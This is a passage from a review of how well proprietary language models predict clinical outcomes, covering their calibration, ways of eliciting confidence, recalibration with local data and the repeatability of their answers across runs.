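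| Shmilovitch and colleagues, death after stroke | GPT-4 (0.89) | PREMISE (0.77) | No |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the language model was compared with. It did much worse in every study where the other model was trained on the same population and used the same structured data. In Basel and Haifa, it was compared with scores and models that other teams had developed on other patients, and conventional models often lose accuracy when used on a new population. Those two comparisons are still fair, because a hospital without its own model must choose between a published score and a language model, and such a hospital has the most to gain. But neither study shows that GPT-4 would predict better than a model trained on local patients.

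Language models compare better with conventional models when they are given clinical notes, which hold information that the coded fields lack and which a language model can use without preparation. How much the notes help depends on what the coded fields already contain. Liu and colleagues found that conventional models did better from structured data at Vanderbilt than in New York, and they think this left less for the notes to add. CatBoost can't easily use the notes to catch up. When they converted the New York notes into numbers and fed them to it, its AUROC fell from 0.723 to 0.666. They advise building a simple model from the structured data and checking how well it does before deciding whether to pay for a language model.

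The prompt also affects performance, though not predictably. Adding solved cases to the prompt raised GPT-4o's AUROC by about 0.10 on MIMIC-IV mortality and Gemini's by 0.04 in New York, but it barely helped GPT-4 in Brown and colleagues' tests, and Liu and colleagues saw no consistent benefit at Vanderbilt. The Basel and Haifa teams asked the same question three and five times, respectively, and averaged the answers, which smooths out random variation and gives a finer ranking than a doctor would get by asking once. Teams that try several prompts on the test patients and publish the best result overstate how well the model will do on new patients, especially when the test set is small.

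The patients also differ between studies. Nearly half of the Basel patients died, and strong, well-known signs distinguished many of them from the survivors. When emergency doctors judge patients fit to go home, they have already screened out the obvious cases, and about one in a hundred of those sent home comes back. An AUROC of 0.75 in the second group may be harder to achieve than 0.85 in the first, so we can learn very little about which of two language models is better by comparing their scores from different studies.

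## Can the probabilities they state be taken at face value?

The probabilities these models state usually can't be taken at face value unless someone has first compared them with what happened to similar patients. GPT-4 was good at ranking patients by their risk of death, both among cardiac arrest patients in Basel and among stroke patients in Haifa. But its average stated risk was close to the actual death rate in Basel and nearly three times the actual rate in Haifa.

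### How a model can rank well and still be wrong

Changing the predicted risks doesn't affect the AUROC if the patients stay in the same order, as the halved risks in the five-patient example showed. General medical knowledge is often enough to get that order roughly right. But a calibrated probability depends on how many patients with the same findings die on a particular ward, which general medical knowledge rarely includes.

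Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the size of the distortion. The researcher sorts the predictions into groups by stated risk, takes the gap in each group between the average stated risk and the share of patients who had the outcome, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (patients in group / all patients) × |share with the outcome − average stated risk|

Here is an invented example with 200 patients, of whom 25 died.

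| Stated risk | Patients | Average stated risk | Deaths | Share who died | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 100 | 10% | 4 | 4% | 0.06 |
| 20–39% | 50 | 30% | 5 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 40–59% | 30 | 50% | 6 | 20% | 0.30 |
| 60% or more | 20 | 80% | 10 | 50% | 0.30 |

The ECE is (100 × 0.06 + 50 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.30) / 200 = 0.155. The share who died rises from each group to the next, so the stated risks rank the groups correctly, but they are too high in all four. Because they are too high in every group, the ECE equals the average stated risk minus the overall death rate, here 28% − 12.5%.

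Errors of this size change decisions. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule for emergency referral: refer the patient when the risk exceeds the harm of an unnecessary referral divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of a missed emergency. If a missed emergency is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A ward that applied this threshold to the stated risks in the table would flag many patients in the lowest group, although only 4% of that group died.

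A low expected calibration error (ECE) proves little by itself, because a forecaster who gives every patient the base rate gets almost zero. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included such a forecaster in a test on 135 decision points from 62 triage cases. The models had to spread their probability over four actions: ask for more information, or recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. The base-rate forecaster had an ECE of 0.009, compared with 0.133 for DeepSeek Flash, 0.203 and 0.241 for OpenAI's GPT Luna and GPT Sol, and 0.317 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models except Gemini beat the forecaster on the Brier score, which also rewards telling cases apart. The study turned the models' reasoning off or down to get fast answers, so they may be capable of better results.

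### Three ways to get a confidence out of a proprietary model

Much of the research concerns the chance that the model's answer, usually to an exam question, is right, rather than the patient's risk.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. The user can request a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer, or present the answer in a second prompt and ask for a rating. This works with every product, but the model generates the rating as text, just as it generates the answer. Asking for words instead of numbers is no safer. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities than people do to both positively and negatively worded expressions, so a doctor and a model can use the same word for different risks.

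Some services also reveal word probabilities. Before it picks each token, a language model computes a probability for every possible next one. If the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as a confidence. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared it with stated confidence on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, mostly in mid-2024. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer came with a higher confidence than a wrong one:

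| Model | Stated confidence (AUROC) | Word probability (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

GPT-3.5's median stated confidence was 100, which made its stated confidence useless for spotting errors. With GPT-4o's word probabilities, 98% of the answers above the best cut-off were right, compared with 66% of those below it. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less sharply, at 95% and 79%. Bentegeac and colleagues could not include Claude and Gemini because their services did not provide word probabilities at the time.

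Word probabilities that are good at flagging wrong exam answers can still be useless as estimates of a patient's risk. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, whether each of 660 hospital patients had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. The word probabilities for "yes" all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, and they ranked patients no better than chance. The expected calibration error (ECE) for sepsis was still only 0.07, because 43% of the patients had it, which is not far from the probability of about 33% that the models gave every patient. For heart failure, which 11% had, the ECE was 0.21 for one model and 0.25 for the other. When Llama was asked to state the risk of heart failure instead, the ECE reached 0.77, so it must have put most patients at close to 90%. Both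 models are old and neither is proprietary, but the mismatch between the two kinds of probability is general. Jang and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer can also push the word probability to nearly 100%, whatever the patient's condition.

The remaining method is to send the same question many times and count how many answers agree. An early comparison of all three methods, from the spring of 2024, used open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment and collected 15 answers to each. Agreement best predicted whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right. For GPT-4, the best AUROC from agreement was 0.79 on diagnosis and 0.71 on treatment, and for GPT-3.5 it was 0.77 and 0.68. Stated confidence was nearly always too high. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so these figures don't describe its current ones.

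Agreement among repeated answers can also misstate the probability of a future event. If a patient has a 20% risk of dying, the best yes-or-no answer is "no". A good model should give that answer every time, but ten unanimous answers would then translate into a risk of 0%. Jang and colleagues estimated the risk of death from ten answers per patient and got an ECE of 0.236 with gpt-oss-120b. This method also takes ten or fifteen times as many queries as asking once.

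### Stated confidence in twelve models

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of stated confidence. It used 655 multiple-choice questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965 questions. The models had to divide 100 percentage points of confidence among four possible answers.

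| Model | Right answers (%) | Mean confidence when right (%) | Mean confidence when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 64.4 | 59.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.7 | 68.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0 | 84.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama OpenBio | 59.2 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| Gemini | 59.1 | 87.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8 | 58.6 | 56.5 |
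| Mixtral-8×7B | 50.6 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0 | 74.5 | 76.4 |

The last two columns matter most, because confidence can warn a doctor of a wrong answer only if it drops when the model is wrong. It hardly dropped. The largest drop was about six points, for Llama-3-70B, and four models were slightly more confident when wrong. GPT-4o's confidence dropped by 5.4 points, but it also varied by about 15 points among its right answers and among its wrong ones. If those scores roughly follow a bell curve, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only about 60% of the time.

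Not all the models were overconfident, however. Omar and colleagues found that GPT-4 averaged 84% confidence with 66% of its answers right, while GPT-4o averaged 63% confidence with 74% right. Yet Bentegeac and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always stated confidence above 80. The two studies used different questions and also asked for confidence in different ways. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for one rating of the chosen answer, whereas Omar and colleagues had the model divide its confidence among the answer options. Stated confidence probably depends on how it is requested as well as on the model.

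Newer models do better on this kind of test. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six proprietary models on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties and used a second prompt to ask how confident they were in their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE (0.060), followed by GPT-5 (0.063), GPT-5-mini (0.091), GPT-5-nano (0.092), Gemini 2.5 (0.094) and GPT-4o (0.127). Gemini 2.5 was right more often than Claude (90.4% against 88.6%) but more overconfident, so higher accuracy doesn't always come with more trustworthy confidence.

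Some of that remaining error is noise. Boie and colleagues calculated the ECE separately for each specialty and averaged the results. With only 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would show an ECE of about 0.02 by chance even if all its answers fell into one confidence group, and more if they spread over several. Noise can't explain GPT-4o's ECE of 0.127, and it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between specialties. Averaged over the six models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident.

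Good calibration on exam questions doesn't carry over to patients, however. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on both with the same open model, which runs on a laptop and outputs a probability for each option without writing any text. Its ECE was between 0.028 and 0.063 on three sets of exam questions and diagnostic cases. For predicting, 24 hours after admission, whether patients in MIMIC-IV would die in hospital, it was 0.286. An exam question has one right answer, which a model that has learned the subject can be sure of, but patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so the model needs to have learned how often each one occurs.

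### Why GPT-5 did well on clinical events

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for a proprietary model. The study took the notes from 702 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III and cut each record at a random moment before discharge. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the notes before the cut and wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, a blood transfusion or a breathing tube, or would die. In a separate step, it read the later notes and labelled each question yes or no.

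On 500 test questions, GPT-5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042 and an AUROC of 0.795. Its Brier score was 0.146, while always predicting 24.8% would have scored 0.200 (lower is better). The published scores imply that the answer was yes for 137 of the 500 questions and that, of the 50 events GPT-5 rated most likely, 41 happened.

GPT-5's ECE of 0.042 is good, and about as low as a test of this size can show. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score roughly 0.04 by chance on 500 questions with predictions sorted into ten groups. But the 500 questions come from only about 50 admissions, with about ten questions each, so a different 50 admissions might give a noticeably different figure.

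GPT-4 did far worse in the earlier tests, and several differences could explain the improvement. One is the base rate. The outcome occurred in 27% of the test questions, which is close to the risks that language models often state whatever the true risk. The average stated risk was 44% in Basel, compared with a death rate of 43%; about 35% in Haifa, compared with 13%; and 31% for MedJev, compared with 2.6%. This is limited evidence, from three different tasks and two models, but the stated risks vary much less than the real ones. A model that behaves this way will look well calibrated when about a third of patients have the outcome and badly calibrated when one in forty does. The base rate was about 5% in Brown and colleagues' intensive care task, where GPT-4 greatly overestimated the risk.

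The mixture of events probably improved the scores too. It is general medical knowledge that hospital patients need transfusions more often than dialysis. A model can use this fact to improve both its AUROC and its ECE without being able to distinguish which of two patients will need dialysis. It loses this advantage when it predicts the same type of event for every patient, as a hospital's alarm does.

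Turtel and colleagues also used a more direct prompt, which asked for the probability of a named event, while Brown and colleagues asked for a verdict and the likelihood that it was correct. A model that first answers "yes" and then rates its confidence has less opportunity to express a risk of 15%.

Favourable conditions can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-120b received the same notes and questions and did badly, with an ECE of 0.127 and a Brier score of 0.199, no better than the constant forecast. Training it on 6,400 of these questions lowered the two scores to 0.040 and 0.145, level with GPT-5. So GPT-5 had either learned something useful about how often such events happen or already been trained on the data. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that either model's training data may have included MIMIC-III or work derived from it. They also used labels from Gemini, and any errors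 in those labels affect every score.

Even new models can give poorly calibrated probabilities when asked for them directly. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for the probability that each patient in a set of written cases needed emergency care. The models ranked clear emergencies above other cases almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, but most of the models tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities. The patients were invented and physicians had classified them, so the results aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's on hospital notes. Still, they suggest that GPT-5's success owed more to the base rate and the mixture of events than to the newer model or the better prompt.

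### Correcting the numbers with local cases

A hospital can recalibrate the risks a proprietary model states, using only data from past patients whose outcomes it knows. It can't retrain the model to state better probabilities, and methods that work inside the model, such as *CURA* (2026), need full access to it.

MedJev is a good example because its errors were so one-sided. Its ranking for death in hospital was excellent, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its average stated risk was 31.2% when 2.6% of patients died. The difference, 0.286, is exactly its ECE, which means that the stated risks were too high in essentially every group. Lee and colleagues corrected them with Platt scaling, which has two parameters:

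log-odds of corrected risk = a × log-odds of stated risk + b

The log-odds are the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk. The parameter b moves all the risks up or down, and a spreads them out or pulls them together. After the correction, the ECE was 0.007 and the AUROC was still 0.926. For readmission within 30 days, the ECE fell from 0.272 to 0.024.

According to the abstract, 50 to 200 labelled patients were enough to lower the ECE to 0.007, but the improvement in the detailed results is smaller. With 50 patients, the ECE for death was about 0.03. With 200, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the binary tasks. At a death rate of 2.6%, about one in four random samples of 50 patients would contain no deaths, so a correction fitted to so few patients can reflect that deaths are rare but very little about how the error varies with the predicted probability. The low ECE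 is valuable only because the model already ranked patients well by risk. Lee and colleagues had adapted the model on MIMIC-IV notes before testing it on MIMIC-IV patients, which may have inflated its ranking performance.

If the base rate is the only problem, correcting a stated probability requires estimating only two rates, the one the model implicitly assumes and the true one. For example, if a model states a 40% risk of death for a patient and behaves as if 30% of patients die, but only 5% on this ward do, the corrected risk is about 8%.

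1. The stated risk corresponds to odds of 0.40/0.60 = 0.667.
2. The model's assumed death rate corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. The patient's details therefore multiplied the odds by 0.667/0.429 = 1.56.
3. The ward's real death rate corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526. Multiplying by 1.56 gives 0.0819.
4. Converting back, 0.0819/1.0819 is a risk of about 7.6%.

At the 9% threshold from earlier, this patient would trigger an alarm before the correction but not after it. In the same setting, the correction lowers a stated 80% to about 33% and a stated 10% to about 1.3%, so patients stay in the same order of risk. This is Platt scaling with a fixed at 1 and only b changed. It assumes that the model weighs the patient's details correctly but starts from the wrong rate. The hospital also has to estimate that starting rate, and it can use the average stated risk over a sample of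 its own patients as a rough guide.

Numbers stated by a proprietary model are harder to correct than MedJev's. Bentegeac and colleagues found that stated confidences came in multiples of five. If stated risks are equally coarse, patients who share a stated 30% will also share a corrected risk. A stated 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so someone has to replace it with a value such as 1% or 99% before correcting it. A hospital that only needs an alarm can skip the correction and choose the threshold that works best on its own reviewed cases, as Yamin and colleagues suggest.

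Neither approach can correct a poor ranking of patients by risk. After recalibration, GPT-4's risk estimates for transfer to intensive care would cluster around the base rate, which would make them well calibrated but of little use to a nurse deciding whom to watch. A single correction for all patients can also hide opposite errors. If a model overestimates the risk for old patients and underestimates it for young ones, the average can be right while the estimates for both groups are wrong.

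The correction also applies only to one task, one patient population and one version of the model. When Lee and colleagues fitted a simpler correction on exam questions and applied it to a set of diagnostic cases, the ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.112. If the provider replaces the model and the new one overestimates less, the old correction will make the predicted risks too low, and an alarm based on them may miss patients it would have flagged before. The hospital then has to collect outcomes again, and at a death rate of 2.6%, even 200 new patients would include only about five deaths.

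## Do they give the same answer when asked again?

Proprietary models usually give the same answer when asked again, but not reliably. In tests published in 2026, researchers asked proprietary models the same medical question twice, and the substance of the answer changed in 0% to about 25% of cases, depending on the model and the question. They use the term "repeatability" for agreement between runs with the same prompt and model version. A saved conventional model, by contrast, calculates the same risk for the same record every time.

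### Where the variation comes from

Most of the randomness is deliberate. The model's probabilities for the next token come from scores, z, and the software draws one token at random according to them. The temperature, T, sets how strongly the draw favours the leading token:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "yes" a 60% probability and "no" 40%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A temperature of T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At 0.5, the odds become 2.25 to 1, and "yes" comes out 69% of the time. At 0.2, it comes out 88% of the time. At 0, the software picks the most likely token instead of sampling. In a long reply, one different word near the start can change everything after it, including the recommendation.

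Temperature 0 should give identical replies to the same prompt, but on a shared server it often doesn't. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The model's scores for possible next words can therefore differ very slightly depending on how busy the server is, even when the prompt is the same.

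At temperature 0, this can change a word only when two tokens are almost tied. At higher temperatures, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Long replies are more likely to change than short ones. If each of 400 tokens had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching, about a third of the replies would differ somewhere.

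Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested the effect of batching alone on an open model, Gemma 4 31B, running on a single graphics processor. Eight programs sent it requests at once, covering 70 prompts five times each. With software that keeps the calculation the same whatever the batch, all 350 replies matched to the last character, but the job took 18% longer. With the software off, the replies varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the conclusion changed on five. Suzuki works for the company that built the reproducible system, which is a reason for some caution, but the only difference between the two conditions was whether the software was on. A hospital that runs an open model itself can remove this variation, but one that uses a proprietary model has to accept the provider's choice.

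Customers are also losing control over temperature. OpenAI does not let users set it for GPT-5 (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025). Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, could not set it for Claude Opus 4.8 through Amazon's Bedrock service. Suzuki tried seven proprietary models, each through two services. The GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models rejected a temperature of 0, and Google's services accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it. Only the older Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at 0, and its conclusion still changed on 4 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service. Users of most of these models can therefore no longer follow the usual advice in older medical papers to set the temperature to 0.

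### How much the temperature matters

*Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy by a Leading Language Model* (2025) tested GPT-4o on four difficult emergency cases. Researchers submitted each case 250 times at each of five temperatures, with and without the physical examination findings, for a total of 10,000 replies. With the findings, GPT-4o's leading diagnosis was right every time at temperature 0 and 89.4% of the time at temperature 1. Accuracy stayed at 100% throughout for carbon monoxide poisoning but fell to 70.4% for ascending cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts.

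Each reply listed three possible diagnoses. Across all repeats, GPT-4o produced an average of 4.5 different diagnoses per case at temperature 0 and 26 at temperature 1, so the lists varied somewhat even at the lowest setting. Four cases are too few to estimate how often a higher temperature would cause harm in a real emergency department, but they show that the effect depends heavily on the case.

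In *Exploring Temperature Effects on Large Language Models Across Various Clinical Tasks*, Patel, Timsina and colleagues (2024) argue that clinical reasoning doesn't need a low temperature, which looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to predict which of 1,283 emergency patients admitted to New York hospitals would die there. At temperatures from 0.2 to 1, its accuracy stayed between 80% and 83%, lower than if it had predicted survival for everyone, and its AUROC stayed between 0.71 and 0.74.

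Their results support that only for averages. GPT-4 caught between 48% and 55% of the deaths at every temperature, but these totals don't show whether it caught the same patients each time. If 100 answers out of 1,000 change from right to wrong and another 100 change from wrong to right, the overall score stays the same. Benchmark scores look steady for the same reason. Over three runs of *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark of clinical cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.6%, 25.2% and 25.8%. Steady scores are useful for comparing models, but they are almost no help in judging whether the answer for a particular patient would change if the model were asked again.

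### GPT-4 on simulated patients

The best-known study of repeatability in clinical prediction is *ChatGPT Provides Inconsistent Risk-Stratification of Patients With Atraumatic Chest Pain* (Heston and Lewis, 2023). Heston and Lewis used a program to simulate patients with chest pain and uploaded the data to the September 2023 version of GPT-4 five times, each time in a separate chat. One set had 10,000 patients described only by the seven yes-or-no items of the TIMI score, which estimates the risk of a serious event within 14 days. Another had 10,000 patients described by the five items of the HEART score, which estimates the risk over six weeks. A third set had 44 items from the history and physical examination and no test results.

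In Heston and Lewis's study, GPT-4's five runs agreed with each other fairly well, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 on the TIMI patients and 0.87 to 0.98 on the HEART patients. The paper also reports that GPT-4 "gave a different risk 45-48% of the time", but this means different from the TIMI or HEART score, not from its own earlier answer.

In each chat, GPT-4 also chose a weight for each item and scored the whole set of patients with those weights, instead of judging each patient separately. Recent aspirin use raised the risk in four of the five TIMI runs, as it does in the real score, and lowered it in the other. A patient whose only positive items are changes on the electrocardiogram and a raised cardiac marker has a TIMI score of 2, and the five sets of weights give 2.45, 1.75, 1.4, 2.8 and 1.4. This twofold difference is serious, but it comes from GPT-4 inventing a new scoring system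 each time, which is not quite what happens when a doctor describes one patient and asks for a risk.

The runs agreed much less on the third set. Heston and Lewis sorted the suggested diagnoses into five categories, such as cardiovascular or pulmonary. All five runs gave the same category for only 5% of patients, and at least three runs did so for 56%. If each run had picked at random from five equally likely categories, at least three would have agreed 29% of the time. However, the program had filled in the 44 items at random, so many of these patients probably had combinations of symptoms that point to no particular diagnosis. The runs may agree more often on real patients.

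*Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (Franc, 2024) describes a larger and cleaner test, also from September 2023. GPT-4 sorted 391 simulated casualties using START, a simple flowchart for labelling each person red (immediate), yellow (delayed), green (able to walk) or black (expected to die). Doctors wrote nine different prompts, and a script sent every combination of prompt and casualty ten times, for a total of 35,190 triages.

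GPT-4 chose the same colour all ten times for 49.3% of the combinations of prompt and casualty. For another 41.5%, its answers were spread over two neighbouring colours. For 2.8%, or 99 combinations, it answered both red and black. This is a poor result for a procedure that is meant to be mechanical. Repeating the same prompt accounted for 14% of the variation and switching between the nine prompts for about 4%, so careful wording alone would not have made the answers consistent.

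Even so, 49.3% is better than it sounds, because all ten answers had to match. If the most common colour had a 93% chance of coming up on each run, all ten runs would show it only 48% of the time, while three runs would all show it 80% of the time. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, point out that in any repeatability study, the share of cases that change at least once can only rise as researchers add runs. They suggest also reporting how often any two runs of the same case disagree, which doesn't automatically rise with more runs.

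### Decisions on which doctors disagree

Some bedside decisions have no agreed right answer, and variation is greatest there. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, wrote four short cases of this kind:

- whether to transfuse a patient with heart failure whose haemoglobin has just dropped below the usual threshold
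- whether to restart a blood thinner soon after a bleeding ulcer
- whether to discharge a patient whose kidney test has worsened slightly
- whether to give a substitute blood thinner around a procedure

In March and April 2025, one study entered each case five times into GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence, a product made for medical questions. The study used their public websites with default settings, as a busy doctor would.

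Landon and colleagues measured the share of runs that gave a model's most common answer. The lowest share was 0.60, which is the minimum possible with five runs and a yes-or-no question, because the most common answer must appear at least three times. Coin flips would average 0.69. Of the 24 combinations of model and case, 12 were unanimous, six split four to one and six split three to two. OpenEvidence accounted for four of the unanimous ones, while Grok 3 gave both answers on every case.

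Doctors disagree about these cases too, so some variation fairly reflects the evidence. But the person asking sees only one reply, and Landon and colleagues found no explicit statement in any model's replies that the case was uncertain. A doctor who asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet about the transfusion would have had a three-in-five chance of being told "observe" and a two-in-five chance of being told "transfuse", with reasons given either way.

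Answers can be stable even when the choice is hard, though. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, which tested treatment decisions using real patients' data, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 gave the same recommendation for the same patient over ten runs.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies cover more cases but measure agreement in different ways, so the table below converts their results into the chance that two runs of the same question give different answers.

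| Study | What had to match | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Landon and colleagues | Yes-or-no decision on four hospital dilemmas | 30% on average for the five general-purpose models |
| Mitsuyama and colleagues | Yes-or-no answer on 60 ethical dilemmas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 0%, GPT-5 3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 7% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Clinical substance of the reply to 150 respiratory questions | ChatGPT-5.5 6%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 11%, Grok 4.1 15% |
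| *Large language models for late-life depression* | Clinical substance of the reply to 30 questions | ChatGPT 10%, Gemini 17%, Doubao 27% |
| Suzuki | Conclusion on 70 questions about device documents | Gemini 3.8 Flash 0%, GPT-6 Astra 5%, Claude Opus 5.5 8%, GPT-6 Luna 10% |

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing ordinary use by patients. They sent 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in early July 2026 and again about ten days later. Respiratory physicians then judged the replies without knowing which model or round they came from. Most of the changes were modest, but the advice on how urgently to seek care changed in a major way for 1.3% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 3.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5.3% with Grok 4.1. Because Xiao and colleagues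 used the public websites, they can't rule out that a provider changed something between the two rounds. *Large language models for late-life depression* compared 30 pairs of replies from each of three chatbots and found major changes in urgency in one pair for ChatGPT, two for Gemini and four for Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. Those numbers are too small to rank the three products confidently.

In the ethics study, *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), stated confidence was a poor guide to which models would repeat their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the highest average confidence of the five models (0.90) but changed its answer on six of 60 cases over three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the lowest (0.77) and never changed an answer, though it refused one case every time. Mitsuyama and colleagues say they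 ran every model at temperature 0, but OpenAI doesn't let users set the temperature for GPT-5, so its 3% probably reflects the default setting.

Suzuki's test, from October 2026, covers the most recent models, but it concerns paperwork for medical devices, not patients. The models checked public documents about blood glucose meters against a stated requirement and answered "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine". Some prompts ran to 500,000 characters. Over five runs in one day through Anthropic's service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its conclusion on 11 of 70 prompts. On one of these, it answered "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times. It cited different passages on 23 prompts, so the evidence it cites can change even when its conclusion does not.

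Suzuki also found that Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a conclusion within a day, but on one or two prompts it reached a different conclusion on the second day, under the same model name. A one-day test would have missed this. When Suzuki reduced the amount of reasoning before the answer, the conclusion changed on more prompts in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. For GPT-6 Luna, the number rose from 14 to 42 of 70. Random steps in the reasoning therefore can't be the main cause of the variation, and longer reasoning may let a model recover from an unlucky start.

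The wording of answers varies far more than their meaning. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 120 exercise plans at temperature 0 for a handful of patient descriptions, and no two were identical. Yet their average similarity in meaning was 0.955, where 1 means the same, the highest of the three models tested. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) also found consistently similar meaning across 30 repeats of each question about H5N1 bird flu. Average similarity scores can overstate agreement, since two long replies can be nearly the same even if only one advises going to hospital that night.

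In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times each and listed the diagnoses, tests and referrals in every reply. Of all the items that appeared in either of two replies to the same question, about 65% appeared in both with GPT-5.3, and about 62% with GPT-5.4. A typical reply named six or seven items, so about five of them would appear again in another reply. The web pages that GPT-5.4 cited overlapped by only 17–18%. Replies overlapped slightly less between the ChatGPT website and the programming interface than within either one, so a repeatability test through one is only a rough guide to the other.

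Consistency also depends on the format of the question. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* reports that ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and three other models gave the same answer across sessions on 93–95% of questions about thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, when only one option was right. The figure was 72–84% when several options could be right, because those questions have more possible answers.

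Newer models aren't always more consistent. *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 in ophthalmology* measured agreement across three runs with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.97, GPT-4 scored 0.84 and GPT-5 scored 0.67.

None of these studies asked a current model for the same patient's risk several times, which is the most important test for clinical prediction. It is therefore unknown how much the risks that GPT-6 or Claude state in writing vary between runs. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran a model called JEV three times on 1,273 exam questions. JEV picked the same option every time on 98% of them, but its probability for that option stayed exactly the same on only 45%. The average change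 was about 1.5 percentage points, which matters only for patients close to an alarm threshold.

### Steady answers can be wrong

A model can repeat the same answer and still be wrong. In *Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models* (2025), Workum, Volkers and colleagues asked five models 100 intensive care exam questions, ten times each at temperature 0. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least eight of its ten answers matched. GPT-4o was consistent on 96 questions, but its consistent answer was wrong on 11 of them (11.5%). Mistral Large 2407 was consistent on all 100 and wrong on 19.

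A doctor who checked an answer by asking GPT-4o again would therefore be warned on the four questions where its answers varied, but falsely reassured on most of the other 11. The exact proportions won't carry over to patients, because these are exam questions and an old model. But the pattern is what we would expect if the errors came from something the model learned wrongly rather than from chance in how it generates each answer.

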